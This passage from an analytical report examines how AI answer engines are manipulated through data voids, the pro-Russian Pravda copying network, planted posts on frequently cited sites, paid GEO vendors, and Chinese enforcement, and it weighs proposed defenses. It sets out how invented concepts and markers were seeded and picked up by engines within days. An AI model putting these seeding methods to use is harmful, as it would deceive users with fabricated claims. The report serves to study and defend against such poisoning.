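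A stricter rule would also block a lot of true information about real topics, such as Harrold-Oklaunion, newly launched products, local events that only one newspaper covered, and small companies with no reviews. Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* points out that honest businesses often look for a name that nobody else uses. An honest launch can therefore look much like an attacker's new term. None of these studies measured how many such topics a stricter rule would block.

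A refusal makes more sense where a wrong answer could do serious damage, as with a supplement for a child. Even there, the engine would do better to report that it found no independent evidence of safety than to suggest that the product doesn't exist. For fragmented and outdated terms, the engine can instead match the term to the familiar concept and answer from pages about that concept. Someone who asks about dual-proof login would then get well-sourced advice on two-factor authentication despite the unusual name.

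### Warning that the evidence is weak

Google tried warnings in ordinary search, including a banner that told users their results might "not have reliable information on this topic". Robertson and colleagues found the banner on 0.021% of their queries in October 2023 and 0.015% in March 2024. By September 2024, it was gone, though the average quality of the sites in the results had hardly changed. While the banner was in use, it appeared on only 2.0% to 2.6% of the pages that their model classified as low-quality voids. For the same query, it could appear or disappear within hours, and it never appeared when the query restricted the search to a single website, even a low-quality one.

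Google showed another banner when a search didn't have many good matches. This banner appeared far more often, on about 1% of the queries. Scarce results are presumably easier to detect than unreliable ones, and a mistake does less harm because it doesn't imply that a website is unreliable. Robertson and colleagues suspect that Google set a very high threshold for the quality banner because it worried more about showing unnecessary warnings than about failing to show necessary ones.

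That worry has some basis. In *Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results*, Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman (2024) showed 1,200 people search results attributed to unfamiliar websites, on unsettled questions about Covid-19. A banner saying the sources' reputations were unknown lowered trust in accurate results from 2.72 to 2.47 on a five-point scale. Google's milder notice, that the results were changing quickly, had no effect on trust. The researchers had too few ratings of the false results to tell whether either banner helped people reject them.

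A quarter-point loss of trust is small on one page of results, but it would recur in every search for a new topic that is real, and such a topic may have only one good source. An answer engine can be more precise than a page-wide banner because it can attach the doubt to a particular claim. "I found this on one website and could not confirm it elsewhere" gives the reader a reason to be careful about that claim without casting doubt on the rest of the answer. A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is much less effective. Sadeghi (2025) argues in *AI and Data Voids* that confident, polished answers are easy to accept despite such disclaimers.

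### Showing the age and number of sources

Guerra and colleagues suggest giving users back some of the cues that a list of search results provides. An engine could state how many independent sources support a claim and how old they are. None of these studies tested such a display on readers, so the case for it is mostly inferred from how the attack worked. Each of the 56 topics had exactly one planted page, so the engine could have told users that only one source supported the claim.

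Age is a less straightforward cue. The most successful pages in the experiment were on a domain over six years old, so showing the website's age would have made them look the most trustworthy. The page's age is more informative, but an attacker can put any date on a page, and the breaking-news pages had dates chosen to fit the event. An engine would do better to show when it first crawled the page. It could also show when a coined term first appeared in its index.

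The display would harm honest newcomers less than a refusal or a general warning would. A new company's customers could still read the answer, and they would see that its only source is the company's own website, which went online last week. That is true, and most of them would expect it. An attacker would see much the same about the planted page, and the obvious next step would be to publish a few more pages under other names. The display would then show synthetic consensus as agreement unless the engine could tell that the sources were connected.

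Golebiewski and boyd want search companies and writers to find risky voids and fill them with good content before someone else fills them. They note that removing bad pages leaves room for new ones. Filling voids in advance works for predictable terms, such as an old medical word or the name of an upcoming event. Nobody can write in advance about a supplement whose name an attacker will make up next week, so for those questions the engine must be able to tell users how little it found.

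## The Pravda network and the dispute over chatbots repeating it

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites that had published more than 15 million articles by late October 2026. Researchers suspect that it exists partly to get Russian propaganda into chatbots' answers. Estimates of how often chatbots repeat such propaganda range from 5% to about 70%, mostly because researchers asked different questions and counted different kinds of answers as repeating it.

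### Fifteen million copied articles

VIGINUM, a French government agency that monitors foreign interference online, exposed the network in February 2024 under the name "Portal Kombat". It linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea. The EU sanctioned the company in July 2025. CheckFirst, a Finnish company that tracks the network, reports in *Introducing our new Pravda network dataset* (2026) that the sites copy posts in bulk from Russian state media, official websites and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and write nothing of their own. CheckFirst counts 88 websites in 47 languages and about 18,000 new articles a day.

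Other counts differ. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) cited a count of 150 sites by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, and a count of 3.6 million articles in 2024 by the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation. CheckFirst's archive holds only about 3 million articles for a longer period, June 2023 to the end of 2024, perhaps because the company removed duplicates.

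The American Sunlight Project warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The evidence for this is mostly indirect. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials that "we can actually change worldwide AI", but his own network is a different one, made up of fake local newspapers. Leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a sanctioned Moscow firm, are more explicit. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes the firm's plans for Wikipedia-style reference sites and phony think tanks that would influence both people and chatbots. So some Russian operators want to change AI answers, though the files don't prove that TigerWeb built the Pravda sites to do it.

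### Training data and live search

An article on a Pravda site can influence a chatbot's answers through training data or live search. In the first case, a crawler copies the article into an archive, a developer trains a model on the archive, and the model picks up some of the article's claim or wording. This may take months, the answer won't cite the article, and the developer can't easily remove the influence afterward. Live search, which is how the hot dog page influenced answers, can have an effect within a day. The answer often cites the article, and the influence stops when the engine no longer retrieves the site.

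CheckFirst reports that the Atlantic Council's DFRLab traced around 40,000 English-language Pravda articles into Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training. The network's English hub alone has published 2.4 million articles. Openly state-run media are far more common in such data. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted 118 million state-media articles from one collection of crawled pages, and state media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur web data.

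An article's presence in the data doesn't show that it changed any answers. The best evidence of an effect comes from research published in Nature and summarized in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Models gave more favorable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English, and the pattern extended to other countries with little media freedom. But those governments influence most of what their national press publishes, so the finding doesn't show that 88 copying sites can do the same to the English-language web.

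Most audits tested chatbots with search available, as ordinary people use them, so a false answer without a citation could have come from the model's training data or from search. If the false story first appeared only a few weeks before the test, the chatbot almost certainly found it by searching. Researchers can also turn search off, but the results still need careful interpretation. Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* (2026) asked the Chinese model Qwen3.7 Plus, without search, about Romania's annulled 2024 presidential vote. The model correctly confirmed the annulment in Russian but wrongly denied it in English and Romanian.

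### Why one audit found 33% and another 5%

The dispute began with NewsGuard's March 2025 audit. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. In October, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh et al., 2025) put the figure at 5%.

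NewsGuard asked every chatbot about 15 false claims in three styles, which UNITED24 Media lists as innocent, leading and malign, and got 450 answers. Alyukov and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 plain yes-or-no questions in English, such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?" They asked each chatbot each question eight times, half from Manchester and half from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

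The choice of topics explains some of the gap. Three of the 13 questions covered broad claims that news outlets had thoroughly debunked, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, and these presumably lowered the average. But five questions came from NewsGuard's own report, and even if those five had produced all 21 false answers, their rate would have been only 13%.

Scoring explains a little more. Alyukov and colleagues criticize NewsGuard for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation, and for not publishing its full prompts or coding scheme, so outsiders can't recount the answers. For a similar audit in 2024, NewsGuard did publish a breakdown, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces. Of 570 answers, 152 repeated a false claim outright and 29 repeated it with a disclaimer. Leaving out the answers with disclaimers would have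 lowered the rate from 32% to 27%.

The style of the prompts probably matters most. In *How AI models have become a new tool for disinformation in Armenia*, Hovhannisyan, Vardanyan and Grigoryan (2026) tested four chatbots with three similar styles and reported the results for each style separately. The chatbots produced propaganda in 7.2% of answers to neutral questions and 4.2% of answers to leading ones. When the prompt told them to play a role, such as a pro-Russian analyst, and argue the case, the rate was 53.3%. The average of the three is about 22%, so an audit that mixed the styles equally would find a propaganda rate about three times as high as one that asked the same chatbots only neutral questions.

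If NewsGuard's chatbots had responded to the styles in the same proportions, neutral questions alone would have given about 11% instead of 33%, and leaving out flagged repeats might lower that to 9%. This estimate is rough because it relies on tests of newer models on other topics, but it suggests that style and scoring could account for most of the gap, with the different mix of chatbots and chance accounting for the rest. The neutral figure is also the better guide to how often a planted page deceives an ordinary user, since someone who tells a chatbot to write propaganda knows that the result is propaganda.

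Chance could be a large factor because both samples are effectively smaller than they appear. All 34 Pravda citations in Alyukov and colleagues' data came from five chatbot-question pairs, and Copilot produced 28 of the citations. Repeating a question mostly produced the same result, so a different set of 13 questions might have given a noticeably different rate. Citations and false answers also came from different products. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim but never cited a Pravda site.

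### Deliberate seeding or data voids

NewsGuard blamed its results on "LLM grooming", the deliberate seeding of false claims online so that language models pick them up. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that if grooming had worked, Pravda links would appear in answers to all kinds of questions. The links appeared only for narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia, and never for the three broad ones. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had encountered data voids and used whatever sources they found. They added that the network copies its sources indiscriminately, whereas a campaign to exploit voids would concentrate on obscure topics.

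This is fairly good evidence that the network has not changed chatbots' answers about the war in general. It is much weaker evidence against seeding through live search, which should produce this same pattern because a planted page is most likely to be used when no other pages cover the claim. Propagandists also partly create these voids by inventing claims, since newspapers seldom report that a laboratory doesn't exist until someone says it does. A network that publishes 18,000 articles a day will fill many voids even if nobody targets them. Whether anyone intended to fill a particular void matters for judging Russia's strategy, but an answer engine has to deal with the page either way.

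The two explanations lead to different remedies. More journalism and fact-checking, which Alyukov and colleagues recommend, should help if the main problem is missing coverage. If it is a known group of sites, removing them looks quicker.

### What later audits measured

*Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counted citations of sources tied to the Russian state, regardless of how the answer used them. It was written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), from a NATO-accredited research center in Riga, counted citations of sources that hostile states own or influence.

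Other audits judged the answers themselves. The British think tank Demos took the claims it tested from ten articles by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an EU-sanctioned outlet, according to Euronews' *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) gives the results. NPR worked with NewsGuard on claims from Russia, China and Iran. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index deliberately chose claims with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's much larger study, described in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), used questions generated automatically from Kremlin propaganda and from news reports about Ukraine.

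| Audit | Answers | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 300 from four chatbots | Five topics about the war, in five languages | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources |
| Demos, July 2026 | About 3,000 from five models | 50 claims from one sanctioned outlet | About 17% supported the claim, 31% used it without giving its origin, 52% rebutted it |
| NPR, August 2026 | 180 from six chatbots | 15 false claims, each in a neutral and a leading form | About three-quarters debunked the claim |
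| Global Disinformation Index, October 2026 | 128 from each of two models | Claims with little mainstream coverage | 70% and 71% repeated the claim |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | 18,263 from four assistants | Latvia's parliamentary election | Cited hostile-state sources in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | Nearly 90,000 from five models | 6,000 on propaganda and ordinary news | Under 10% matched Kremlin narratives |

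Greene and Shapiro mainly blame small samples for the alarming results of earlier work. Their own sample is by far the largest, and it is strong evidence about the average. But Alyukov and colleagues got a low figure from only 13 questions, so how questions are chosen and scored probably matters more than how many are asked.

The Global Disinformation Index's 70% is compatible with an average below 10% because it applies only to topics chosen for their thin coverage. It also counts any repetition of a claim, even with a warning. When the researchers asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Claude attributed the claim to Russia's defense ministry and added that it had found only Russian state media reports and no independent confirmation. That answer is close to ideal, but it still counts as repeating the claim. Among answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented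 it as true in 28% and Mistral's model in 48%. As a share of all answers, that is about 20% for Claude and 34% for Mistral. These figures are fairer to compare with the 5%, and they are still much higher.

Mistral also answered inconsistently when asked about Volnoye eight times. It sometimes stated as fact that the village had fallen and sometimes found no evidence that it had. A single test of one question can therefore make a model seem more or less likely to repeat unsupported claims than it is.

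Unlike the other audits, NPR's compared the chatbots with a useful baseline, ordinary search engines. It counted a search as a failure when every relevant result on the first page repeated the false claim. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often, and Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of the claims it summarized. NPR also scored strictly, so a Meta AI answer that accepted the false premise and raised doubts only in its sixth paragraph didn't count as a debunking.

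In September 2026, Reporters Without Borders examined whether chatbots comply with the EU's block on the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, which began shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) reports that most chatbots still gave users access to the outlets' content. An accurate answer that quotes RT would count against a chatbot in this study, though it would pass most of the other tests.

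### State media in Russian-language answers

The Pravda network accounts for a small share of the citations. Only two links in the ISD audit led to it, and it accounted for 1% of the hostile-state citations during the Latvian election. Openly Russian state media and institutions supplied most of the rest. Publishing 15 million articles has apparently not led chatbots to cite the Pravda sites as often as the outlets those sites copy, at least on the subjects in these audits.

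Data voids don't explain the Latvian results well, since hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics. Language seems to matter more. Maristany de las Casas found little difference between English, Spanish, French, German and Italian, but none of his questions were in Russian. In Policy Genome's audits, Russian state or state-linked media appeared with 14 of 98 Russian answers and none of the 98 matching English ones. During Sweden's 2026 election, 20.9% of Russian-language answers cited hostile-state sources. In Latvia, such sources didn't appear more often as the vote approached, which led Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues to blame the assistants' retrieval practices more than any coordinated campaign.

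One reason may be that a Russian question retrieves mostly Russian pages. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a language model for European languages, observes that most Russian-language web content comes from inside Russia, where the law suppresses some views altogether. Access may also matter. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) points out that leading newspapers in democracies usually sit behind paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free to read. An engine may therefore be unable to open much of the good coverage of a topic.

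The assistants' answers in Latvia were generally factual. Any harm would come from sending voters to state outlets that the assistants rarely identified as such.

### Excluding attributed sites

Several of these organizations want AI companies to change how they treat certain sources. Maristany de las Casas suggests blacklisting Russian state-attributed sites or labeling them clearly, FDD asks companies to rank state-controlled media lower, and the Global Disinformation Index proposes keeping an up-to-date exclusion list.

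Some of the organizations that measure the problem also sell services related to it. NewsGuard sells reliability ratings and safety services for AI companies, and licenses its data on Russian propaganda to US government bodies. CheckFirst publishes statistics about the Pravda network for free but charges for a feed of its articles and domains. The Global Disinformation Index is a not-for-profit company, but it tested its own proposed remedy. Greene and Shapiro, whose findings are more reassuring, call for more support for auditing tools like theirs. Alyukov and colleagues reported no funding or competing interests.

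The Global Disinformation Index tested its idea on Claude with a list of 191 sites to exclude. Without the list, the sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers, and with it they appeared for only one. But the answers agreed with the false claims about as often in both conditions (10 and 13 of the 34). The sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit, but if the listed sites were the main reason for the false answers, removing nearly all of them should have produced a clear improvement. The claims may have reached Claude through other pages, or the wording of the questions may have been enough to produce the false answers.

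New domains can get around a list, because a list can include a site only after someone has noticed and attributed it. In 2025, covert influence operations overtook official state media as the largest source of Russian false claims about the war in NewsGuard's database (NewsGuard, 2025). The most prolific of these operations uses AI-enabled websites. According to Hovhannisyan and colleagues, the Social Design Agency's leaked strategy calls for tens of thousands of clone sites.

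Propagandists can also publish through sites that nobody would put on a blocklist. ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted, alongside reliable sources on alleged war crimes, so blocklisting RT would not have stopped it. CheckFirst found more than 1,900 links to Pravda sites in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Grok cites individual posts on X, including some by influencers who spread RT's material. Blocking Wikipedia or X to keep out this content would do far more harm than good, so an engine would need to recognize the copied text wherever it appears.

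Someone also has to decide what belongs on the list. An engine could use the EU's sanctions, which have a legal basis but cover few sites. It could also use databases like those NPR drew on, from the French government, CheckFirst, the American firm Recorded Future and think-tank researchers. Broader categories quickly become political. FDD, a Washington think tank, admits that no term for state-aligned media is perfect, and it is concerned about Qatar and Turkey as well as Russia and China. A company that applied one government's view of hostile media worldwide would give that government some control over what people in other countries can find.

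Answer engines also have good reason to cite such sources sometimes. Someone who asks what Russia claims about Volnoye needs the defense ministry's statement. Because Claude had read state media's reports of the capture, it could warn the user that only state media had reported it. If the engine had excluded those reports, it might have found nothing, and the user would have been no better prepared for the same claim on social media. The Global Disinformation Index itself accepts citations of state and even sanctioned sites if the answer names the source and gives context.

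Chatbots don't yet reliably warn readers when they cite a known source of disinformation. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim, but only one identified the site as a known source of disinformation. Ten presented its story as one side of "conflicting reports". An engine could label each page with the source's ownership before the model reads it, so the warning doesn't depend on the model recognizing the domain.

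An answer engine could then treat copies and originals differently. Excluding the Pravda sites loses almost nothing, because their articles are available from the outlets they copied. The engine can keep the original TASS report, label it as Russian state media, and count all the copies as one source, however many sites and languages they appear in. This would remove the false appearance of agreement that a large copying network can create. It would not help much with a new site whose owner is unknown and whose story appears nowhere else.

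## An experiment with ordinary posts on the sites that AI search cites most

Someone who wants to plant a claim doesn't need their own website. Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested what ordinary account holders can achieve by posting on sites that answer engines already cite. Within seven days, eight of the ten engines tested had cited a concept the researchers made up. Posts on a widely discussed subject did much worse.

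### Which sites the engines cite

In March 2026, the researchers put 120 questions to ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Grok, Perplexity and six Chinese engines (Doubao, Wenxin, Yuanbao, DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen). The questions covered products, technical details, current events, and people's experiences and opinions, and about half were in Chinese. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

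Some engines concentrate their citations on a few sites far more than others do. DeepSeek's top 20 domains supplied 20.5% of its citations, while Wenxin's supplied 70.8%. Wenxin belongs to Baidu, and a fifth of its citations went to Baijiahao, Baidu's publishing platform. Altogether, Baidu's domains received 24.4% of Wenxin's citations, 13.7 times their share on the other engines. Doubao favored the sites of its owner, ByteDance, about as strongly. A site's high rank in an engine's citations may therefore reflect who owns the site more than how reliable it is.

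The top-20 lists of two engines typically had only six or seven domains in common, and a Chinese engine and an English one shared even fewer. An attacker therefore has to choose sites for a particular engine, though all ten engines cited SMZDM, a Chinese shopping site. Grok gave 52 citations per question and supplied more than a third of the data, so any ranking of sites by total citations favors the sites Grok cites most.

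### Who can post there

Between six and ten of each engine's ten most-cited domains let ordinary users publish. Professional publishers also use sites like YouTube, so ordinary users did not necessarily write most of the cited pages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of three research agents, 16.7% to 23.4% of the retrieved addresses were on platforms for user-generated content, mostly Reddit.

In April, the Fudan team tried to open three accounts on each of 22 frequently cited sites and publish up to 20 harmless posts from each account. Fifteen sites had low or medium barriers to both opening accounts and posting. On 18 sites, review took minutes or caused no visible delay. Medium and GitHub asked only for an email address, and many of the Chinese sites asked for a phone number.

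Liu and colleagues call this mismatch a "citation–governance gap". The engine chooses which pages to cite, but another company decides who can publish them. That company's moderators check a post against their own rules and have little reason to consider whether an engine will later present it as evidence.

The researchers mostly chose prominent sites that accept posts from the public, so the 15 of 22 is not a share of all cited sites. Some of the most valuable targets were also among the hardest. Reddit, the top source for both Google and Grok, requires new users to build up a reputation score, and its communities are strict about deleting posts. Toutiao, Doubao's top source, requires at least 1,000 followers. But these barriers apply to new accounts, and an attacker may be able to pay someone who has an established one.

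### How a made-up number identifies a post

Like Guerra and colleagues, the researchers put invented details, here called markers, in their posts so they could trace an answer back to a post. They invented the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", a supposed method for managing spacecraft fuel. According to the posts, a research institute (also invented) had reported in a white paper that the protocol reduced cavitation, the formation of bubbles in the fuel, by 94.7%.

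Before publishing, the team asked all ten engines about the protocol, and two researchers judged whether any answer contained a specific claim about it. The share of engines giving such an answer had to be below 5%, which meant none of the ten. The team also checked ordinary web searches. If an answer later mentioned the institute or the 94.7%, that detail had almost certainly come from one of the posts.

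Markers also work on subjects that are already well covered. One set of posts discussed whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years and included a made-up statistic that AI already completes 91.3% of their tasks.

The researchers counted citations and markers separately. A marker in an answer shows that the engine used the post, but not that it endorsed the claim, since the answer could repeat the 94.7% figure and then cast doubt on it. An answer could also reflect a post's general opinion without repeating any of its distinctive claims, and the marker count would probably miss that.

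### What the posts achieved

In the main test, the researchers used ordinary accounts to post 27 articles, with one article per topic on each of nine sites. The third of the three topics was an invented ergonomic keyboard. ChatGPT drafted the articles, and the researchers edited them for AI search by adding subheadings, questions with answers, and statistics or references.

Over the first seven days, the engines gave 1,004 answers. Of these, 176 (17.5%) cited a planted post and 75 (7.5%) contained a marker. The table shows the results by topic, counting each engine's answers only from the day it first cited a post on that topic.

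| Topic | Engines that cited a post | Answers citing a post | Answers with a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 129 of 205 (63%) | 66 of 205 (32%) |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 31 of 85 (36%) | 4 of 85 (5%) |
| Future of junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 16 of 85 (19%) | 3 of 85 (4%) |

These percentages overstate how often users would have seen the planted posts that week, because they exclude engines that never cited a post and, for the other engines, the days before their first citation. If the 1,004 answers were split evenly among the topics, planted posts appeared in about 39% of all answers on the concept, 9% on the keyboard and 5% on programmers. Some results for single engines also come from very few answers, such as Yuanbao's 100% rate for the concept, which is based on five counted answers.

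Citing a post did not always mean using it. Perplexity cited posts about the concept in 13 of 35 answers but never repeated a marker, while Doubao repeated one in 23 of 35 answers.

The weak result on programmers suggests that existing coverage dilutes a planted post, but this was only one topic, and its questions were also of a different kind. The keyboard was as new to the web as the fuel protocol, yet its posts did much worse. My best guess is that the questions explain the difference. The keyboard questions ranged from what suits a given use to whether to buy, and engines could presumably answer much of that from pages about real keyboards. An invented name may therefore help an attacker less than a question that no other page can answer.

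The researchers then repeated the test with ten more invented topics, including a snack shop, a theme park and a television show. For each topic, they published one post on each of Sohu, YouTube and CSDN, the sites that had worked best in the main test. The posts affected some answers on nine of the ten topics. The exception was a scented storage box, whose name the engines seem to have misread. Of 2,100 answers, 680 (32.4%) cited a post and 604 (28.8%) contained a marker, so when the engines cited a post on these invented topics, they usually used its content.

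A single citation in a topic's 210 answers would have counted as a trace, but the lowest count among the nine topics was 47. The published margin of error for the 32.4% (about plus or minus two percentage points) is too narrow because it assumes that every answer is independent. The same engines answered the same questions every day, and the rates for individual topics ranged from zero to 58%.

### One post on a favored site, or forty elsewhere

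To compare sites directly, the researchers wrote five pairs of articles about real but obscure travel destinations. The articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. In one pair, for example, one article said that a three-day tour cost about $250, while the other warned of hidden costs that pushed the trip above $400. The researchers put one article from each pair on a site that the engines often cited and the other on a site that they rarely or never cited.

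The article on the favored site appeared first in all five pairs. The team then added more posts on the other sites to see how many it would take for any engine to cite one. The site that needed the fewest took 20. Forty posts on a self-hosted WordPress site got no citations within a week.

These numbers can't be used to calculate how many posts on bad sites equal one on a good site, because the destinations, the sites and the time the engines had to find each post all varied. But the direction agrees with the results of Guerra and colleagues, whose pages did best on an established domain. Germain's hot dog article did succeed on a personal website within a day, perhaps because search engines had already indexed the site.

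Adding posts on one favored site seemed to help less. The researchers published between 1 and 20 articles on Sohu about each of six invented products, and citations rose from 24 for the product with one article to 128 for the product with 20. Each product had a different number of articles and went online at a different time, so the test can't separate the effect of volume from the effects of topic and time available for indexing. The ten-topic test shows how much results can differ between topics even with the same number of posts. An answer can also cite several posts at once, so the product with 128 citations wouldn't necessarily have been seen by five times as many users.

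### Citations that outlast the post

Doubao cited the invented concept on the first day, while ChatGPT and Wenxin took three to five days. After eleven days, the researchers deleted all 27 articles and kept querying the engines for four more days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted articles about the concept every day, and several other engines cited them occasionally. Citations of the keyboard articles disappeared from Qwen but turned up in Yuanbao and Doubao.

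The engines were probably using saved copies or outdated indexes. Four days is too short to tell how long this lasts. In the meantime, a moderator who removes a false post can't be sure that it will disappear from AI answers, and a user who follows the citation can't read the page to check the claim.

### A $14 purchase

To see whether anyone sells this service, the team posed as researchers who wanted publicity and paid a Chinese GEO vendor $14 to promote "PedoSAT", an imaging technique the team had made up. Within 28 minutes of payment, the vendor had published 13 posts on five sites. An hour later, Doubao cited one of the posts on Sohu and repeated some of its markers.

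This test covered one purchase, one topic and one confirmed engine, so it can't establish a success rate for the industry. It shows that the route from paying a vendor to appearing in an AI answer can be short and cheap. The vendor also got around a barrier that had stopped the researchers. Four of its posts were on Toutiao, and its accounts had previously posted about unrelated businesses.

Liu and colleagues found 13 vendors that advertised GEO services. The five in the English-language market had entry prices from $29 to $2,500 a month and advertised only monitoring and content writing. The number of vendors that offered to place posts on other sites is three in the paper's text but six in its table, all of them Chinese.

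Estimates of the market's size vary too widely to be much help. *中国GEO行业市场发展报告2026* (易观分析, 2026) valued the Chinese market at 250 million yuan, while *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks* (Lv) cites an estimate of 34.9 billion yuan for 2025, about 140 times as much. *从9.9投毒到千元承诺包，AI的榜一大哥谁都能当？* (古廿, 2026) describes packages that cost from 9.9 yuan (under $2) to several thousand and promise a place in AI recommendations. The same question can produce a different answer with another model, wording or account, so vendors are selling only a chance of appearing, and buyers can't easily tell what they are getting.

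### Official action against paid seeding

Chinese authorities took up the problem after March 15, 2026, when the state broadcaster's annual consumer rights program exposed vendors that flooded websites with promotional articles to influence AI answers, as CGTN (2026) reported. In one case, AI systems recommended a smart wristband that did not exist. The program also publicized the trade. Three months later, 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) found that vendors were still in business and were using milder names for their services, such as "source management".

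Johnson (2026), in *Regulating AI Marketing In China*, explains that China's existing rules on advertising, unfair competition and consumer rights already cover fabricated promotion. In April, the market regulator began a six-month campaign on internet advertising. Its targets included AI-generated advertisements and networks of rented accounts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation issued notice on key tasks* (2026).

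The internet regulator began a separate campaign that month against AI abuses, including "AI data poisoning". 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) reports that the first phase dealt with more than 26,000 accounts and 6 million pieces of content. Those totals cover many kinds of AI abuse, including unregistered models and missing labels, so they don't show how much paid seeding the regulator found.

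The known penalties are small. In June, Beijing officials fined a GEO vendor called Baifu 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. Baifu had invented a 49% market share and other figures about itself and posted them on several sites to raise its ranking in AI answers. 杨 (2026), in *虚假宣传GEO服务，自己制作牌匾送自己，百付科技被市监部门罚款5万元*, adds that Baifu had bought the award plaques on its office wall. IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026) reports that a Shenzhen vendor received the same fine in October for inventing industry ratings and posting them on several social platforms. One vendor in the Fudan survey charged $1,130 a month, so about six months' fees from a single client would cover such a fine.

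Both cases involved plain falsehoods, which are the easiest to punish. In *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界*, the competition-law scholars 陈 and 朱 (2026) point out that officials can penalize a made-up ranking without proving that any AI repeated it or that any customer believed it. Proving that a vendor disrupted an engine is harder and would take repeated tests over time, because answers vary. It is also unclear how the law applies to statements that are true individually but misleading together. The scholars want vendors to keep records of what they publish and where, and warn that deleting the original article may not be enough, which fits the Fudan team's results.

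China also has voluntary GEO standards that cover contracts, pricing and manipulation, according to *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* (Pentzek, 2026). Google's spam policy addresses some of the same conduct in Google's search results, but it is a company rule and carries no fines.

### Three defenses that nobody has tested

Liu and colleagues suggest that engines should limit their reliance on any one domain, give less weight to recent posts on sites open to everyone, and look for signs of coordinated posting. They did not test these ideas.

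A limit on each domain would help against someone who puts 20 articles on Sohu, but it would have done little in the main test, where each topic had only one article on each site. It could also encourage attackers to spread their posts across several sites, as the $14 vendor already did, where the posts would look more like independent agreement. The limit would also worsen answers to narrow questions that only one specialist site answers well. Where an engine can identify the account behind a post, a limit on each account makes more sense, since thousands of unrelated people may publish on the same domain.

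DeepSeek's results give only weak support to the case for diversity. Its citations were the least concentrated, and it cited no planted post in either the main test or the ten-topic test, but it may have been slower to index the posts. Kimi's citations were nearly as spread out on news and opinion questions, yet once Kimi had found the invented concept, it cited it in 13 of 20 answers. In October, DeepSeek announced that its new search service filters out GEO manipulation, though 寻空 (2026) cautions in *留给GEO的时间不多了 AI推荐需更可信* that announcing a filter doesn't prove it can recognize every case.

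Giving less weight to recent posts would probably have prevented many of the citations in these tests, most of which lasted only a week. It would also give moderators time to remove bad posts before an engine used them. But an attacker can wait, and a lower weight has little effect on a post with no competition, such as the hot dog article. The delay would also hurt honest users whenever a forum post is the first report of a software fault or a product recall. Checking that a page still exists before citing it would have fewer drawbacks and would directly address the problem of the deleted articles.

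Coordinated posting is the most distinctive sign of a paid campaign. The vendor's 13 posts appeared within half an hour, from accounts that normally covered other subjects. However, a company announcing a real product also publishes similar text on many sites at once. An engine could count matching posts as a single source instead of removing them, as it could with the Pravda network's copies, so that honest announcements aren't penalized. Vendors could respond by spacing out their posts and having a language model reword them. Looking for matching posts would also miss a single post on a favored site, which was enough in the travel test.

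It is also hard for either the publishing site or the engine to recognize a campaign alone, because the site can see an account's history and login details, while the engine can see which posts its answers cite. Liu and colleagues say that the detection and false-alarm rates are unknown. Counting how many of their 17,211 citations each rule would remove, and how many answers would lose their only source, could at least give a first estimate of the harm to honest publishers.

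## One altered forum page and many deep-research reports

A new post can influence an answer engine only if the engine finds it, and some posts in tests by Liu and colleagues were never found. A comment added to a page that engines already retrieve is more likely to reach them. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell Tech measured how much this helps in a May 2026 study, which they later revised. After they added one sentence to one page, three deep-research agents named an invented product or business in 22% to 37% of their reports.

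### Many searches that find the same pages

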